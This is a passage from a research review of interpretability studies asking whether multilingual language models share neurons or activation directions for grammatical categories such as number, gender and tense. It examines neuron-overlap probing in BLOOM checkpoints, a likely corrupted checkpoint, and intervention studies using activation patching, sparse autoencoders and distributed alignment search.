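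This weakness could favour the same neurons in every language. A linear probe adds a constant to its weighted sum, and Poisson training fits that constant to inputs that include hundreds of neurons. Suppose those neurons together add about 3 to the score for "plural" on a typical word, and the constant is −3 to offset them. When the search starts with almost no neurons, every word gets a score near −3, or a 5% probability of being plural. If 20% of words are plural, the cross-entropy is 0.94 bits. A neuron that adds 2 to every word's score would lower the cross-entropy to 0.74 bits, although it carries no information about whether a word is singular or plural.

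The search would be more likely to select that neuron because it corrects the constant. A neuron with steady, high activations in all languages could correct the constant in each of them, which would increase their overlap. It is unclear how often this happens, because training on random subsets also discourages large weights on neurons with constant activations. Refitting the constant for each candidate subset would prevent the problem with little extra computation.

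The choice of data for the search matters less. According to the paper, the search selected neurons by the probe's log-likelihood on the test words, whereas the two earlier studies used validation words. This would inflate any score on the same test words, but the 43-language study reports only how much the languages' lists of selected neurons overlap. Chance patterns in the Finnish test words are largely unrelated to those in the Polish ones, so they would tend to make the lists less similar.

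More seriously, the study does not report how well the selected neurons predict each category. The probe in the 2020 study extracted almost no information from Latin, which the 2022 study also includes. If the new probe fails on Latin in the same way, its top 50 neurons are close to arbitrary, and their low overlap with those of other languages is not evidence of how the model represents Latin.

The study also lacks an upper reference point for overlap. One could get it by splitting the Spanish data in half, selecting 50 neurons from each half and counting how many the two lists share. If the lists shared 45 neurons, an overlap of 10 between Spanish and French would mean that the two languages mostly rely on different neurons. If the lists shared only 12, the same overlap would mean that Spanish and French are almost as similar as the method can detect.

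## Neuron overlap during training and transfer between languages

Developers often fine-tune a multilingual model on English examples and then use it in languages for which they have no examples. Researchers call this zero-shot cross-lingual transfer. Stańczak and colleagues suggested in 2022 that it works because languages share neurons for grammar, but they measured only the overlap. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (Wang, Minervini and Ponti, 2024) measured both overlap and transfer at several points in the training of BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, and found that they are correlated. But the model's general quality could explain much of this correlation, and one of the most influential data points probably comes from a corrupted file.

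### Probing BLOOM as it learns

The BigScience research collaboration trained BLOOM on text in 46 natural languages. Unlike BERT, BLOOM processes text from left to right and predicts the next token. BigScience published checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. Wang and colleagues used BLOOM models with 560 million parameters (6 usable checkpoints), 1.1 billion (8) and 1.7 billion (4). They discarded several other checkpoints because files labelled as different training steps contained the same model.

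At each checkpoint, they selected 50 neurons for each language and attribute, using the same kind of latent-variable probe and greedy search as the 43-language study. The data came from 13 languages, including Arabic, Basque, Chinese, Hindi and Tamil. To choose which layers to study, they first probed seven layers of the fully trained smallest model for 11 attributes. Number and gender had the most overlap, with peaks at layers 13 and 17 of 25, so they measured number, gender and part of speech in those two layers at the checkpoints.

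Some attributes showed little sharing. In the fully trained smallest model, the overlap averaged over layers was 15% for tense but only 7% for case and 8% for mood, compared with 4.9% expected by chance. Chance overlap is lower in the wider models, at 3.3% and 2.4%, which may partly explain why the smallest model had the highest overlap for most of its training.

### The drop at the last layer

For all 11 attributes, overlap fell sharply at BLOOM's last layer. By contrast, the 2022 studies found significant overlap in the last layer of multilingual BERT and XLM-R.

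Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models learn to predict. BERT learns to restore hidden words, so its last-layer vector at a position has to describe the word at that position. BLOOM's last-layer vector for "dogs" has to describe what might come next, such as "bark" or "are". Whether "dogs" is plural matters there only to the extent that it affects the next word, and that effect differs between languages. For example, a plural adjective often follows the Spanish noun "perros", but English adjectives have no plural form.

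*Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2025) reports a similar drop in BLOOM's final layers for neurons that respond to concepts such as "earthquake". It suggests that these layers specialise in producing words of a particular language. This alone would not explain the contrast with BERT, because the paper also finds that the final layers of multilingual BERT and XLM-R retain strong information about which language the text is in. The distinction between the current word and the next one is a better candidate explanation. To test it, one could probe BLOOM's last layer for the grammatical number of the next word and see whether the overlap returns.

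### Two sudden collapses

Overlap rose steadily during training, as Wang and colleagues had expected, but only in the largest model. In the smallest model, it rose and then fell to almost nothing at step 600,000. In the middle one, it collapsed at step 400,000 and later recovered. At both checkpoints, transfer to other languages was mostly no better than chance, and performance in English was also worse.

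They suggest that small models are more likely to pass through bad configurations during training, and that overlap may grow reliably only above a certain model size. They acknowledge that an error in saving the checkpoints could also have caused the drop, but an earlier study found a similar drop in XLM-R.

For the smallest model, a faulty file is the more likely explanation. In *There might be some thing wrong with the 500,000 and 600,000 step*, TingchenFu, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, measured each checkpoint's perplexity on English sentences. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 50 equally likely tokens. Perplexity fell from 392 at step 1,000 to 50 at step 400,000, but was 320,322 at step 600,000. BLOOM's vocabulary has 250,880 entries including padding, according to training settings posted in *Problem with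 bloom-1b7 finetuning*, so the step-600,000 checkpoint did worse than guessing uniformly at random, which would give a perplexity of 250,880.

Yet the finished model was fine. It comes from step 659,500, according to the version history of BigScience's *bloom-560m*. If the file is genuine, the model went from near its best to worse than random guessing, then recovered in the last 9% of training. Riemenschneider and Frank excluded two checkpoints of this model because they appeared to be corrupted, citing TingchenFu's thread.

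ErikaaWang had also reported the duplicate files, in *Please, check the intermediate models you uploaded seriously!!!*, and asked BigScience to check that the others were from the right steps. The study's code is hosted under the same account name, so its authors probably had their own doubts about the files.

The evidence about the middle model is weaker. Its collapse also affects English and is limited to one checkpoint. A faulty file could explain this, but so could a temporary failure in training. If both files are faulty, there is little reason to think that overlap needs a minimum model size to grow steadily.

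### Does overlap predict transfer?

To measure transfer, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned every checkpoint on English examples of two tasks and tested it in other languages. They used 11 languages for part-of-speech tagging and seven for natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

They calculated two kinds of correlation. The averaged version compares mean overlap with mean transfer, using one data point per checkpoint. The pairwise version compares each language's overlap with English to the model's performance in that language, using one data point per language at each checkpoint.

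| Model | Inference, averaged | Inference, pairwise | Tagging, averaged | Tagging, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560m | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 1b1 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| 1b7 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.53 |

All the pairwise correlations are statistically significant. The averaged correlations for the largest model are not, but this is weak evidence against a relationship, because with four data points, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. The averaged correlation for inference in the smallest model is also just short of significance (p = 0.052).

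One collapsed checkpoint can produce a high correlation by itself. Suppose five healthy checkpoints have overlaps of 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24% and inference accuracies of 51, 48, 52, 48 and 51%. Their correlation is zero. Adding a sixth checkpoint with 5% overlap and 33% accuracy, both close to chance, raises it to 0.88. The actual correlation for the smallest model, 0.81, could therefore mostly reflect the difference between healthy and collapsed checkpoints. Recalculating the correlations without the two collapsed checkpoints would show whether it does, but would leave only five and seven points for the averaged versions.

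The collapsed checkpoints cannot explain the whole relationship, because the largest model had no collapse and its pairwise correlations are still above 0.5. But the pairwise correlations reflect both changes during training and lasting differences between languages. French may share more neurons with English than Tamil does at every checkpoint, and transfer from English may also work better for French because the two languages have more words in common. These differences would produce a positive correlation even if neither overlap nor transfer changed during training.

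The pairwise p-values also overstate the evidence. For inference, they match a calculation that counts each language at each checkpoint as an independent point, giving 42, 56 and 28 points. But the seven languages tested at the same checkpoint are not independent, since a single broken file lowers all their scores.

The model's general quality is an obvious common cause of overlap and transfer. As training goes on, the model represents every language better, which improves its performance on both tasks. Better representations also make the neurons for number easier to identify, which by itself raises the measured overlap. Overlap and transfer would then rise together even if the model did not use the shared neurons.

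The similar results for the two tasks also point to general quality as the explanation. If shared grammatical neurons made transfer work, overlap should predict transfer better for tagging, which is a grammatical task, than for inference, which depends largely on meaning. Yet the pairwise correlations are about as high for inference. This is only suggestive, because inference also requires some grammar and the two tasks use different languages and scores.

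Performance in English would be a useful control. If overlap still predicted transfer among checkpoints that were equally good in English, general quality would be a less convincing explanation. The study shows that overlap is a reasonable indicator of how well a BLOOM checkpoint transfers, but it does not show that shared neurons cause the transfer.

### The same rise in concept neurons

Work by Riemenschneider and Frank independently supports the rise in overlap itself. They studied units inside BLOOM's feed-forward layers, which are different from the coordinates that the latent-variable probe selects. They avoided zero-shot transfer as a measure because fine-tuning changes the model and test scores can depend on superficial cues such as shared words.

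They took 200 concepts, collected English sentences with and without each one, and machine-translated them into the other languages. They scored every unit by how well its activation separated the two groups of sentences. In the 560-million-parameter model, the overlap between two languages' top 500 units rose during training to about one sixth, while chance would give less than 1%. The overlap was highest in layers 10 to 17, close to where Wang and colleagues found the most overlap for number and gender.

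This result does not depend on the latent-variable probe or the corrupted checkpoints, but it is about concepts rather than grammar, and its overlap figures are not comparable with those of the grammar study. The two studies used different units. Riemenschneider and Frank also gave the model translations of the same sentences, whereas the grammar study used a different treebank for each language. Using the same content should make the lists of top units more alike across languages.

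They also tested whether the units affect what the model writes. They took the units found from Spanish sentences about a concept, set them to their typical values for that concept, and let the model generate text without a prompt. The model wrote mostly in Spanish at training step 10,000 but mostly in English by step 400,000, though still about the concept. By then, the units seem to have represented the concept more than the Spanish words for it.

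### Choosing a bridge language

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages*, tried to use neuron overlap to predict which intermediate language, or bridge, would work best for translating between a given pair of languages. Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024, translated 47.0% of Arabic words correctly into Hebrew. When prompted to translate each word into English first, it got 64.5% right.

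They count a feed-forward unit as active when its activation is above zero, and assign to each language the units that are most often active on its text. They then find the units shared by the source and target languages. In the middle layers, they measure how strongly the activations of these shared units depend on those of units specific to each candidate bridge language, and choose the candidate with the strongest dependence.

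The method improved word translation, but so did always translating through English. The table shows the average gain over direct translation, in percentage points, calculated from the published results for the 12 language pairs that do not include English.

| Model | Bridge chosen from neurons | Always English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 9.8 | 8.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.1 | 5.0 |

With Llama, the method chose English for nine of the 12 pairs, and all of its advantage over always using English came from the other three, where the source language is Indonesian. With Mistral, always using English was better. So the experiment is good evidence for using a bridge language but weak evidence for using neurons to choose it.

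Xu and colleagues also do not test the 2022 claim about grammar, because they do not check whether the units encode number or tense. A unit that is often active on both Arabic and Hebrew text could be responding to punctuation, a topic or almost any other input. Their results do show that overlap need not follow language families. In Llama, Arabic was slightly more similar to French (0.479) than to Hebrew (0.470), although Arabic and Hebrew are related. They attribute this to the mix of languages in the training data.

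### Bilingual models and an untrained baseline

In models such as BLOOM, languages have different amounts of training text and can all influence one another. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* by training small bilingual models from scratch. Each model was trained on English and one of 15 other languages, with 64 million sentences available per language. Some models had both languages from the start, while others had English added only after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 training steps, which made the first language more dominant.

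For each model, the researchers selected the 5% of attention and feed-forward units (about 3,200) most associated with English grammar. They then compared these units across models with different first languages. If English grammar builds on the first language, a German-first model and a Spanish-first model should share more of these units than a German-first model and a Japanese-first model.

Wang and colleagues compared two languages within a single BLOOM model, whereas Issam and colleagues compared one language, English, across separate models. A unit's position in a network is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect models that start from unrelated random weights to encode grammar in the same positions. Comparing separate models therefore makes most sense if they start from the same weights.

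Even untrained models can have overlapping units, because random weights make some units respond more strongly to certain inputs. Issam and colleagues control for this with a partial correlation between overlap and the syntactic distance between the first languages, holding the overlap in untrained models constant. The overlap in untrained models is a better baseline than one that assumes every unit is equally likely to be selected. A similar control for BLOOM would be to run the latent-variable probe on a model with random weights.

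When both languages were present from the start, the partial correlation between distance and overlap was 0.12, which was not significant. When English was added at step 16,000, the correlation was −0.23, a weak tendency for models with more similar first languages to share more units for English. The correlation reached −0.37 when English was added at step 48,000 and the model first read a translation of each test sentence into its first language. BLOOM and multilingual BERT learn their languages together, so their training most resembles the first condition, which showed no clear effect of language similarity.

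Issam and colleagues also showed that the selected units affect how the model handles English grammar. When they set these units to zero, accuracy at distinguishing grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences fell by about three percentage points, compared with less than one for random units. But the experiment removed all the selected units, not just those shared by models with different first languages, so it does not show that the overlap itself helps.

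Attention units seem to matter most for the influence of the first language. When the models read a translation first, removing attention units tended to harm models more if their first language was similar to English. Removing feed-forward units showed no such pattern. Xu and colleagues, like Riemenschneider and Frank, count only shared feed-forward units, so their studies could miss part of how one language influences another.

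## Tests of shared grammar by intervening on models

Neuron overlap shows which neurons a probe relies on in each language, but the model might rely on others. Since 2022, several groups have looked for shared grammar by changing a model's activations and observing what it predicts. Their experiments are good evidence that languages share directions in activation space for number agreement, and fairly good evidence for some other kinds of grammar. The evidence that languages share individual neurons, as the 2022 overlap study claimed, is weaker, and the results in multilingual BERT are mostly negative.

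### Concepts, directions and coordinates

The claim that two languages share grammatical number can mean three things:

- **The same concept.** The model distinguishes singular from plural in both languages and handles the distinction similarly, for example in the same layers. The vectors involved may be unrelated.
- **The same direction.** There is one vector $u$ such that moving a representation along $u$ makes it more plural in both languages.
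- **The same coordinates.** A small set of neurons carries number in both languages.

A shared direction implies a shared concept, but languages can use the same neurons without sharing a direction. Suppose English plurals have higher activations than singulars on neurons 12 and 40, while Spanish plurals have higher activations on neuron 12 and lower ones on neuron 40. The neuron overlap is 100%, but the English direction is $(1, 1)$ and the Spanish one is $(1, -1)$. These are at right angles, so moving a Spanish word along the English direction does not make it any more plural.

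Languages can also share a direction without sharing a meaningful set of neurons. If the direction has equally large entries for all 768 neurons, no set of 50 matters more than another, so small differences in the data determine which ones a search selects. Rotating all the vectors can also change which neurons are selected, but not the angle between two directions.

### Swapping one neuron at a time

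In 2022, Mueller and colleagues measured how much each neuron affects a model's choice between verb forms such as "observes" and "observe". They compared multilingual BERT with XGLM, a multilingual model with 564 million parameters that predicts text from left to right, as BLOOM does. They also tested BERT-like models that were each trained on one language. The languages were English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They ranked the neurons from all layers together, 9,984 in multilingual BERT and 25,600 in XGLM.

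For a prompt such as "The doctor near the cars", they computed how strongly the model prefers the wrong verb form:

$$y = \frac{p(\text{observe})}{p(\text{observes})}.$$

They then ran the model on "The doctors near the cars" and recorded the activation of one neuron $z$. Finally, they ran the original prompt again with that activation in place of the neuron's own. The neuron's natural indirect effect is the average relative change in the ratio:

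$$\text{NIE}(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y_{z\,\text{swapped}}}{y} - 1\right].$$

If the swap raises $y$ from 0.20 to 0.25, the effect is 0.25. Because the new activation comes from a real sentence, the swap avoids a weakness of the first interventions on ranked neurons, which set activations to zero or shifted them by very large amounts.

For each language and sentence structure, Mueller and colleagues took the 30 neurons with the largest effects. In XGLM, the overlap between English and the other languages was significantly above chance for every structure. In multilingual BERT, the overlap was mostly not significant, except for some structures in which other words separate the subject from the verb. Two random sets of 30 neurons out of 9,984 have a less than 0.4% chance of sharing two or more, so the overlaps that were not significant were probably no more than one neuron in most cases.

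Even in XGLM, most agreement neurons were specific to one language. Different sentence structures within a language shared many more neurons than different languages did.

The result for multilingual BERT matters because Stańczak and colleagues made their 2022 claim about this model and XLM-R, both masked models trained to restore hidden words. Mueller and colleagues could not test XLM-R because it splits too many of their nouns and verbs into several tokens. Their BERT result does not refute the 2022 claim, because the two studies ranked neurons for different purposes. BERT could encode a noun's grammatical number in the same last-layer neurons across languages but use other neurons to choose a verb.

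Testing neurons one at a time may also work poorly in multilingual BERT. When Mueller and colleagues swapped all its neurons together, the verb choice often barely changed, but swapping a well-chosen subset had a very large effect. Many of the other neurons made the wrong verb form slightly more likely, and together they cancelled out the subset's effect.

The study included a control that the overlap studies lacked. In English, the top agreement neurons barely overlapped with those that matter for common word pairs, such as "police officer", or for plausible descriptions, such as "red apple", so they are unlikely to be neurons that help with every task. But they may partly respond to particular words. When the researchers replaced the nouns and verbs with shorter, more common ones, the top neurons for the same structure changed considerably. English and French, which have many words in common,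 also had the most overlap in their top neurons.

The study partly supports shared coordinates in XGLM but gives little support for them in multilingual BERT. It supports a shared concept in both models, because the layers where neurons had large effects were similar across languages.

### One number direction for English and Spanish

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, tested Google's Gemma 2B for a direction shared between English and Spanish, using sentences in which several words separate the subject from its verb. They began with activation patching, which runs the model on two sentences that differ only in the subject's number and copies the output of one component from one run into the other. If this changes the model's verb prediction, the component matters to that prediction.

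In both languages, information about the subject reached the verb's position mainly through the same attention head (a component that copies information from earlier positions in the text) in layer 13. Ferrando and Costa-jussà collected this head's outputs for many English sentences and computed the direction along which they vary most. The outputs for singular and plural subjects fell on opposite sides along this direction.

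They then used the English direction on Spanish sentences. Adding a multiple of it to the head's output made the model prefer a plural verb after a singular subject, and subtracting it did the reverse. In one example, the ten most likely next words initially included "era", "es" and "fue", all singular forms of "to be". After the intervention, the plural forms "son" and "eran" replaced them, while most of the other predictions were unchanged.

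Several units in the later feed-forward layers take input from this direction. One unit in layer 13 promotes "are" and "were" when its activation is positive and "is" and "has" when it is negative, and has a similar effect on the Spanish verbs in the test. Another, in layer 17, is active only after plural subjects and promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English. So Gemma has a shared signal for number across languages, but some of the units that use it to promote verbs specialise in certain languages. Counting shared feed-forward units would therefore understate how similarly Gemma handles number in English and Spanish.

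Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a similar attention head in Gemma 7B and in Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction flipped the model's preferred Spanish verb form after plural subjects but only weakened its preference for the correct form after singular ones. The study is strong evidence for a shared number direction in these models, but English and Spanish are fairly similar, and all the models come from one family.

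### Neurons that serve many concepts

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, extended the search to 23 languages and more kinds of grammar. They avoided studying single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They cite an earlier finding that a neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Changing such a neuron to test its role in grammar would also change its other functions.

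Suppose a model has only two neurons and encodes "plural" along the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and "past tense" along $(0.8, -0.6)$. Increasing the first neuron's activation by 1 moves the representation 0.6 units towards "plural" and 0.8 units towards "past tense". Adding $(0.6, 0.8)$ instead moves it one unit towards "plural" and leaves tense unchanged. A probe could predict number perfectly from the two neurons together, although neither encodes only number.

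The 50 neurons that a search selects may be enough to predict grammatical number, but each may also serve other purposes, and many unselected neurons may also help encode number. A neuron selected for both Polish and Finnish may serve a different function in each language.

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions like $(0.6, 0.8)$ without using any grammatical labels. It is a small network that rewrites a model's activation vector $x$ as a sum:

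$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + \varepsilon(x).$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is on the current input. The vector $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity $\sum_i f_i(x)$, so most features are inactive on any given input. The penalty also tends to make the active features too weak. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore used a version with separate weights to determine whether a feature is active and how strongly.

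They trained autoencoders on the middle layer of two models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. More than 90% of Llama 3's training text is English, while Aya's developers designed it for 23 languages. Each autoencoder has eight times as many features as the layer has neurons, or 32,768 for Llama.

In principle, one could also run dimension selection on features instead of neurons. The latent-variable probe would suit features well because it sets unselected inputs to zero, which is a feature's usual value. A Gaussian would fit these mostly zero activations poorly. The main difficulty would be the size of the search, since greedily choosing 50 of 32,768 features takes about 1.6 million evaluations, 44 times as many as choosing 50 of BERT's 768 neurons.

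### Shared features in 23 languages

Brinkmann and colleagues trained a linear probe for each language and grammatical concept, using labels from Universal Dependencies. Each probe took the sum of the activations over a whole sentence and predicted whether the concept was present. The researchers then estimated how much each feature influences the probe's output. Exact measurements would require a separate run for every feature, so they used an approximation:

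$$\text{effect of feature } i \;\approx\; \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\,\big(f_i^{\text{patch}} - f_i^{\text{clean}}\big).$$

Here $m$ is the probe's output. One activation comes from an input with the concept, and the other from a reference input without it. Because the slope can change between the two, they evaluated it at ten points along the way.

For each language and concept, they kept the 32 most influential features. They measured the overlap between two languages as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap reached 50% for some concepts, which means about 21 shared features, while two random sets would share 0.03 on average. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 of the studied languages that have grammatical gender. The overlap was about as high in Llama as in Aya, so a model apparently doesn't need balanced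 training data to develop shared features.

The study also measured how much the lists of multilingual features for different concepts overlap, a baseline missing from the 43-language neuron study. The average overlap between two concepts was only 13.9%. It was 40.6% for singular and masculine, which many languages express in the same word, such as French "il". So most features that languages share for a concept are fairly specific to it.

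Three properties of the method could still exaggerate the sharing. The text used to train the autoencoders was mostly English, so they may have few features for grammar that English lacks. They would then have to represent other languages with features learned from English. The autoencoder for Llama still reconstructed other languages reasonably well. By the study's measure, replacing the real activations with reconstructions preserved 93% of the model's performance in English, 85% in Turkish and 81% in Chinese, the lowest of the nine languages tested.

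Summing activations over a sentence can also make the results depend on sentence length. A 30-word sentence is more likely to contain a plural than a five-word one, and its summed activations are larger. A feature that is active on nearly every word could therefore help predict "plural" in every language just because its sum increases with length. The low overlap between concepts suggests that such features are not the main explanation, but comparing sentences of the same length would be a better test.

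Finally, the ranking depends on a probe's output, so it shows which features the probe uses. The same is true of the next experiment, in which Brinkmann and colleagues removed features and measured the probes' accuracy. They called a feature multilingual if it was on the lists of at least two languages. Removing all multilingual features from Llama's activations reduced average accuracy to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%.

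That second figure is more informative, because a feature counts as "multilingual" even if only two closely related languages share it. A few features that serve many languages seem to account for most of what the probes use. The probes relied less on features that were on only one language's list, but this comparison is not entirely fair, since features on several lists are probably also the most influential within each language. Comparing shared and unshared features of equal influence would fix this.

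### Steering translations

Brinkmann and colleagues tested the model itself by having it translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they controlled a single feature. They chose one multilingual feature each for number, tense and gender by looking at the words that activated it. They then set that feature to a multiple of its highest natural activation and left the rest of the vector unchanged, including the reconstruction error. With the tense feature set this way, the model might translate a present-tense sentence into the past tense.

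They measured success by giving the finished translations back to the model, without any intervention, and checking whether a probe's label had changed. Intervening on one feature often changed the translation as intended, though for some concepts it often failed. The labels for other concepts rarely changed, so the interventions were fairly selective.

This is better evidence for shared grammar than the probes' loss of accuracy, because the same feature changed the model's text in different languages. However, the researchers had to tune the strength for each concept and language, usually to values higher than any that occur naturally. Extreme values often made the model produce nonsense, such as one word repeated endlessly. Some features with a large effect on the probe also had no comparable effect on the model's output. Antverg and Belinkov had similarly found that neurons can encode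 information that the model doesn't use.

The study supports the view that languages share directions, but it does not show that they share coordinates, because each feature is a direction that can have sizeable entries for thousands of neurons.

### Agreement units in seven models

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied individual neurons in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Mistral. Their main test set covers 67 grammatical phenomena in English, with 1,000 pairs of sentences for each, one grammatical and one not. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1% of neurons, across all layers, whose activations differed most in size between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

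They then set the selected neurons to zero and had each model choose the grammatical sentence in new pairs. Accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 points for random neurons. The drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Gemma.

When the researchers replaced activations with an average instead of zero, accuracy fell by 7.9 points for the selected neurons and 5.8 points for random ones. This 2.1-point gap is much smaller than the 6-point gap under zeroing, so much of the larger gap may depend on the replacement value.

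The comparison between languages involved no intervention and used only Gemma, which has 87,040 neurons across its layers. It compared the top 870 neurons for agreement in each language. Russian and English shared 10.0% of them (about 87 neurons), and Chinese and English shared 2.2% (about 19). Random sets of that size would share 1% (about 9).

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also compared subject–verb agreement in many more languages. The overlap in neurons ranged from zero, for pairs such as Tamil and Breton, to 72% for Czech and Serbo-Croatian. Across the 57 languages for which they had complete grammatical descriptions, pairs with more similar syntax shared more neurons. But Czech and Serbo-Croatian also have many similar words, and the analysis did not separate the effect of vocabulary from that of syntax.

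These neurons may encode something different from the ones in the 2022 overlap study. Stańczak and colleagues looked for neurons that distinguish singular from plural, whereas Kryvosheieva and colleagues looked for neurons that distinguish correct agreement from errors. Their method could also pick out neurons that respond to any odd sentence. To check for this, they replaced nouns or verbs in correct English sentences with others that changed the meaning but kept the grammar intact. The neurons that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement neurons by 13.3%, while the neurons for different types of agreement overlapped with one another by 15% to 23%. So some of the overlap between languages might also reflect a general response to strange sentences.

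The study gives correlational evidence that languages share coordinates, mainly when the languages are similar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that other axes might reveal structure that the model's own neurons do not.

### Units that follow a language's script

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with shared grammar. They studied what characterises the units associated with a particular language, looking at both feed-forward units and sparse autoencoder features in two Llama and two Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

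To find these units, they measured how often each one is active on text in each language, scaled the frequencies to add up to 1, and computed their entropy. Suppose a unit is active on 60% of Hindi tokens and 5% of tokens in each of three other languages. The scaled frequencies are 0.8, 0.067, 0.067 and 0.067, and their entropy is 1.04 bits, compared with a maximum of 2 bits for four languages. Low entropy means the unit is associated with one or a few languages.

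A unit for a shared grammatical concept would fail this test. If a unit is active on plural nouns, and these make up 20% of tokens in each of the four languages, its entropy is 2 bits, the maximum. The method therefore excludes the units that shared grammar predicts. The remaining units can show how a model distinguishes Hindi from English, but not whether it uses a common representation for the plural.

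The selected units depend heavily on script. When Verma and colleagues converted Hindi from Devanagari to Latin letters, almost entirely different units became associated with it. Across languages, the overlap between native and romanised text was typically below 0.3, and romanised text had almost no overlap with English. Shuffling the words in each sentence had much less effect, even though it destroys most of the syntax. In languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean, the overlap between normal and shuffled text often exceeded 0.7.

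The models seem to use these units to produce text in the right language. In Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the activations of units specific to native-script Hindi with their averages on English text made the model switch to fluent English. Larger models could translate romanised text fairly well, so poor comprehension does not explain why romanised text activates different units.

Verma and colleagues see their findings as complementing those of Brinkmann and colleagues. A model can have a shared plural feature alongside separate units for each script. The study by Verma and colleagues doesn't directly support or contradict any of the three claims about grammar, but it raises the possibility that script affects grammatical features too. One could test this by checking whether the multilingual plural feature is also active on plurals in romanised Hindi.

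### Moving a direction from one language to another

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues ran the broadest test of shared directions in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (August 2026). They learned a direction from sentences in one language and tested whether it controls the same grammar in others. The tests covered 15 languages and used mGPT, tiny-aya-base and two Llama 3.2 models, which have 1 to 3.4 billion parameters.

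They studied three constructions:

| Construction | English example | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb number agreement | The man / men near the cabinet is / are | 12 |
| Gender of pronouns | James / Mary lied because he / she | 13 |
| Questions about an object | I know that / what she saw | 7 |

In the last construction, "I know that she saw" needs an object, such as "the dog", while "I know what she saw" is complete.

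Boguraev and colleagues decided against sparse autoencoders because training one twice can give different features, and because autoencoders also find seemingly meaningful features in untrained models. Instead, they used a method called Distributed Alignment Search, which learns one direction for a specific purpose. Let $b$ be the model's vector for a sentence with a singular subject, $s$ the vector for the same sentence with a plural subject, and $a$ a direction of length 1. The intervention replaces $b$ with

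$$b' = b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\,a.$$

This gives $b$ the same position along $a$ as $s$ and leaves the part of $b$ at right angles to $a$ unchanged. For example, let $b = (3, 1)$, $s = (-1, 2)$ and $a = (0.6, 0.8)$. The positions of $b$ and $s$ along $a$ are 2.6 and 1.0, so the intervention moves $b$ by $-1.6$ along $a$, to $(2.04, -0.28)$. Training adjusts $a$ until the intervention makes the model predict "are" instead of "is".

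Swapping the positions of two Italian sentences along a direction learned from English tests whether that direction also works in Italian. Each new position comes from a real sentence, so the method does not need the extreme values that steering often requires.

For all three constructions and in all four models, directions transferred to other languages significantly better than to two controls. One control tested choices between unrelated words, such as "dog" and "give", and the other applied a direction learned for one construction to a different construction. Number directions trained on "is" and "are" also worked for verbs such as "has" and "have", so their effect is not limited to one pair of words.

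Transfer was stronger between languages with more similar syntax, but not consistently stronger between languages in the same family. One would expect this pattern if languages have similar but not identical directions. Suppose singular and plural Italian sentences differ along a direction $w$, at an angle $\theta$ to the English direction. Swapping along the English direction then moves an Italian sentence only $\cos^2\theta$ of the distance it should move along $w$, which is about half when $\cos\theta = 0.7$.

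Similar syntax may not be the cause, because languages with similar syntax also tend to have more related words and share more tokens. Boguraev and colleagues did not have enough data to separate these influences. Directions did transfer between languages with different scripts, so shared tokens cannot be the whole explanation.

Model size by itself had no significant effect on transfer. This does not support the 2022 suggestion that larger models share less, though four models of similar size are a weak test of it.

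This study supports shared directions more broadly than the earlier ones because it reports interventions in many languages and on models from several developers. However, the sentences all follow simple templates, and even if a direction can control the verb, the model may also use other information to choose it. Boguraev and colleagues give the example of Arabic, which has a dual as well as a singular and a plural. A direction from English might change the number of an Arabic verb without showing how the model handles the dual.

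### How shared directions can look like shared neurons

Similar directions could also produce the neuron overlap that Stańczak and colleagues reported, even if no individual neuron is special. Suppose each language has a direction for grammatical number whose 768 entries follow a bell curve, and its top 50 neurons are the ones with the largest entries, positive or negative. If the directions for two languages have a cosine of 0.5, their top 50 lists will share about 10 neurons on average, or 20%, which is about what the 2022 study found. The match is only approximate because greedy search ranks neurons somewhat differently.

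To help separate the two explanations, one could apply the same random rotation to multilingual BERT's vectors in every language, select the top 50 coordinates again and recount the overlap. If the overlap stayed near 20%, similar directions would be enough to explain the result. If it fell towards the 6.5% expected by chance, the model's own neurons would matter. De Varda and colleagues found that a model's own axes match linguistic properties only slightly better than random ones, which suggests that the fall would be small.

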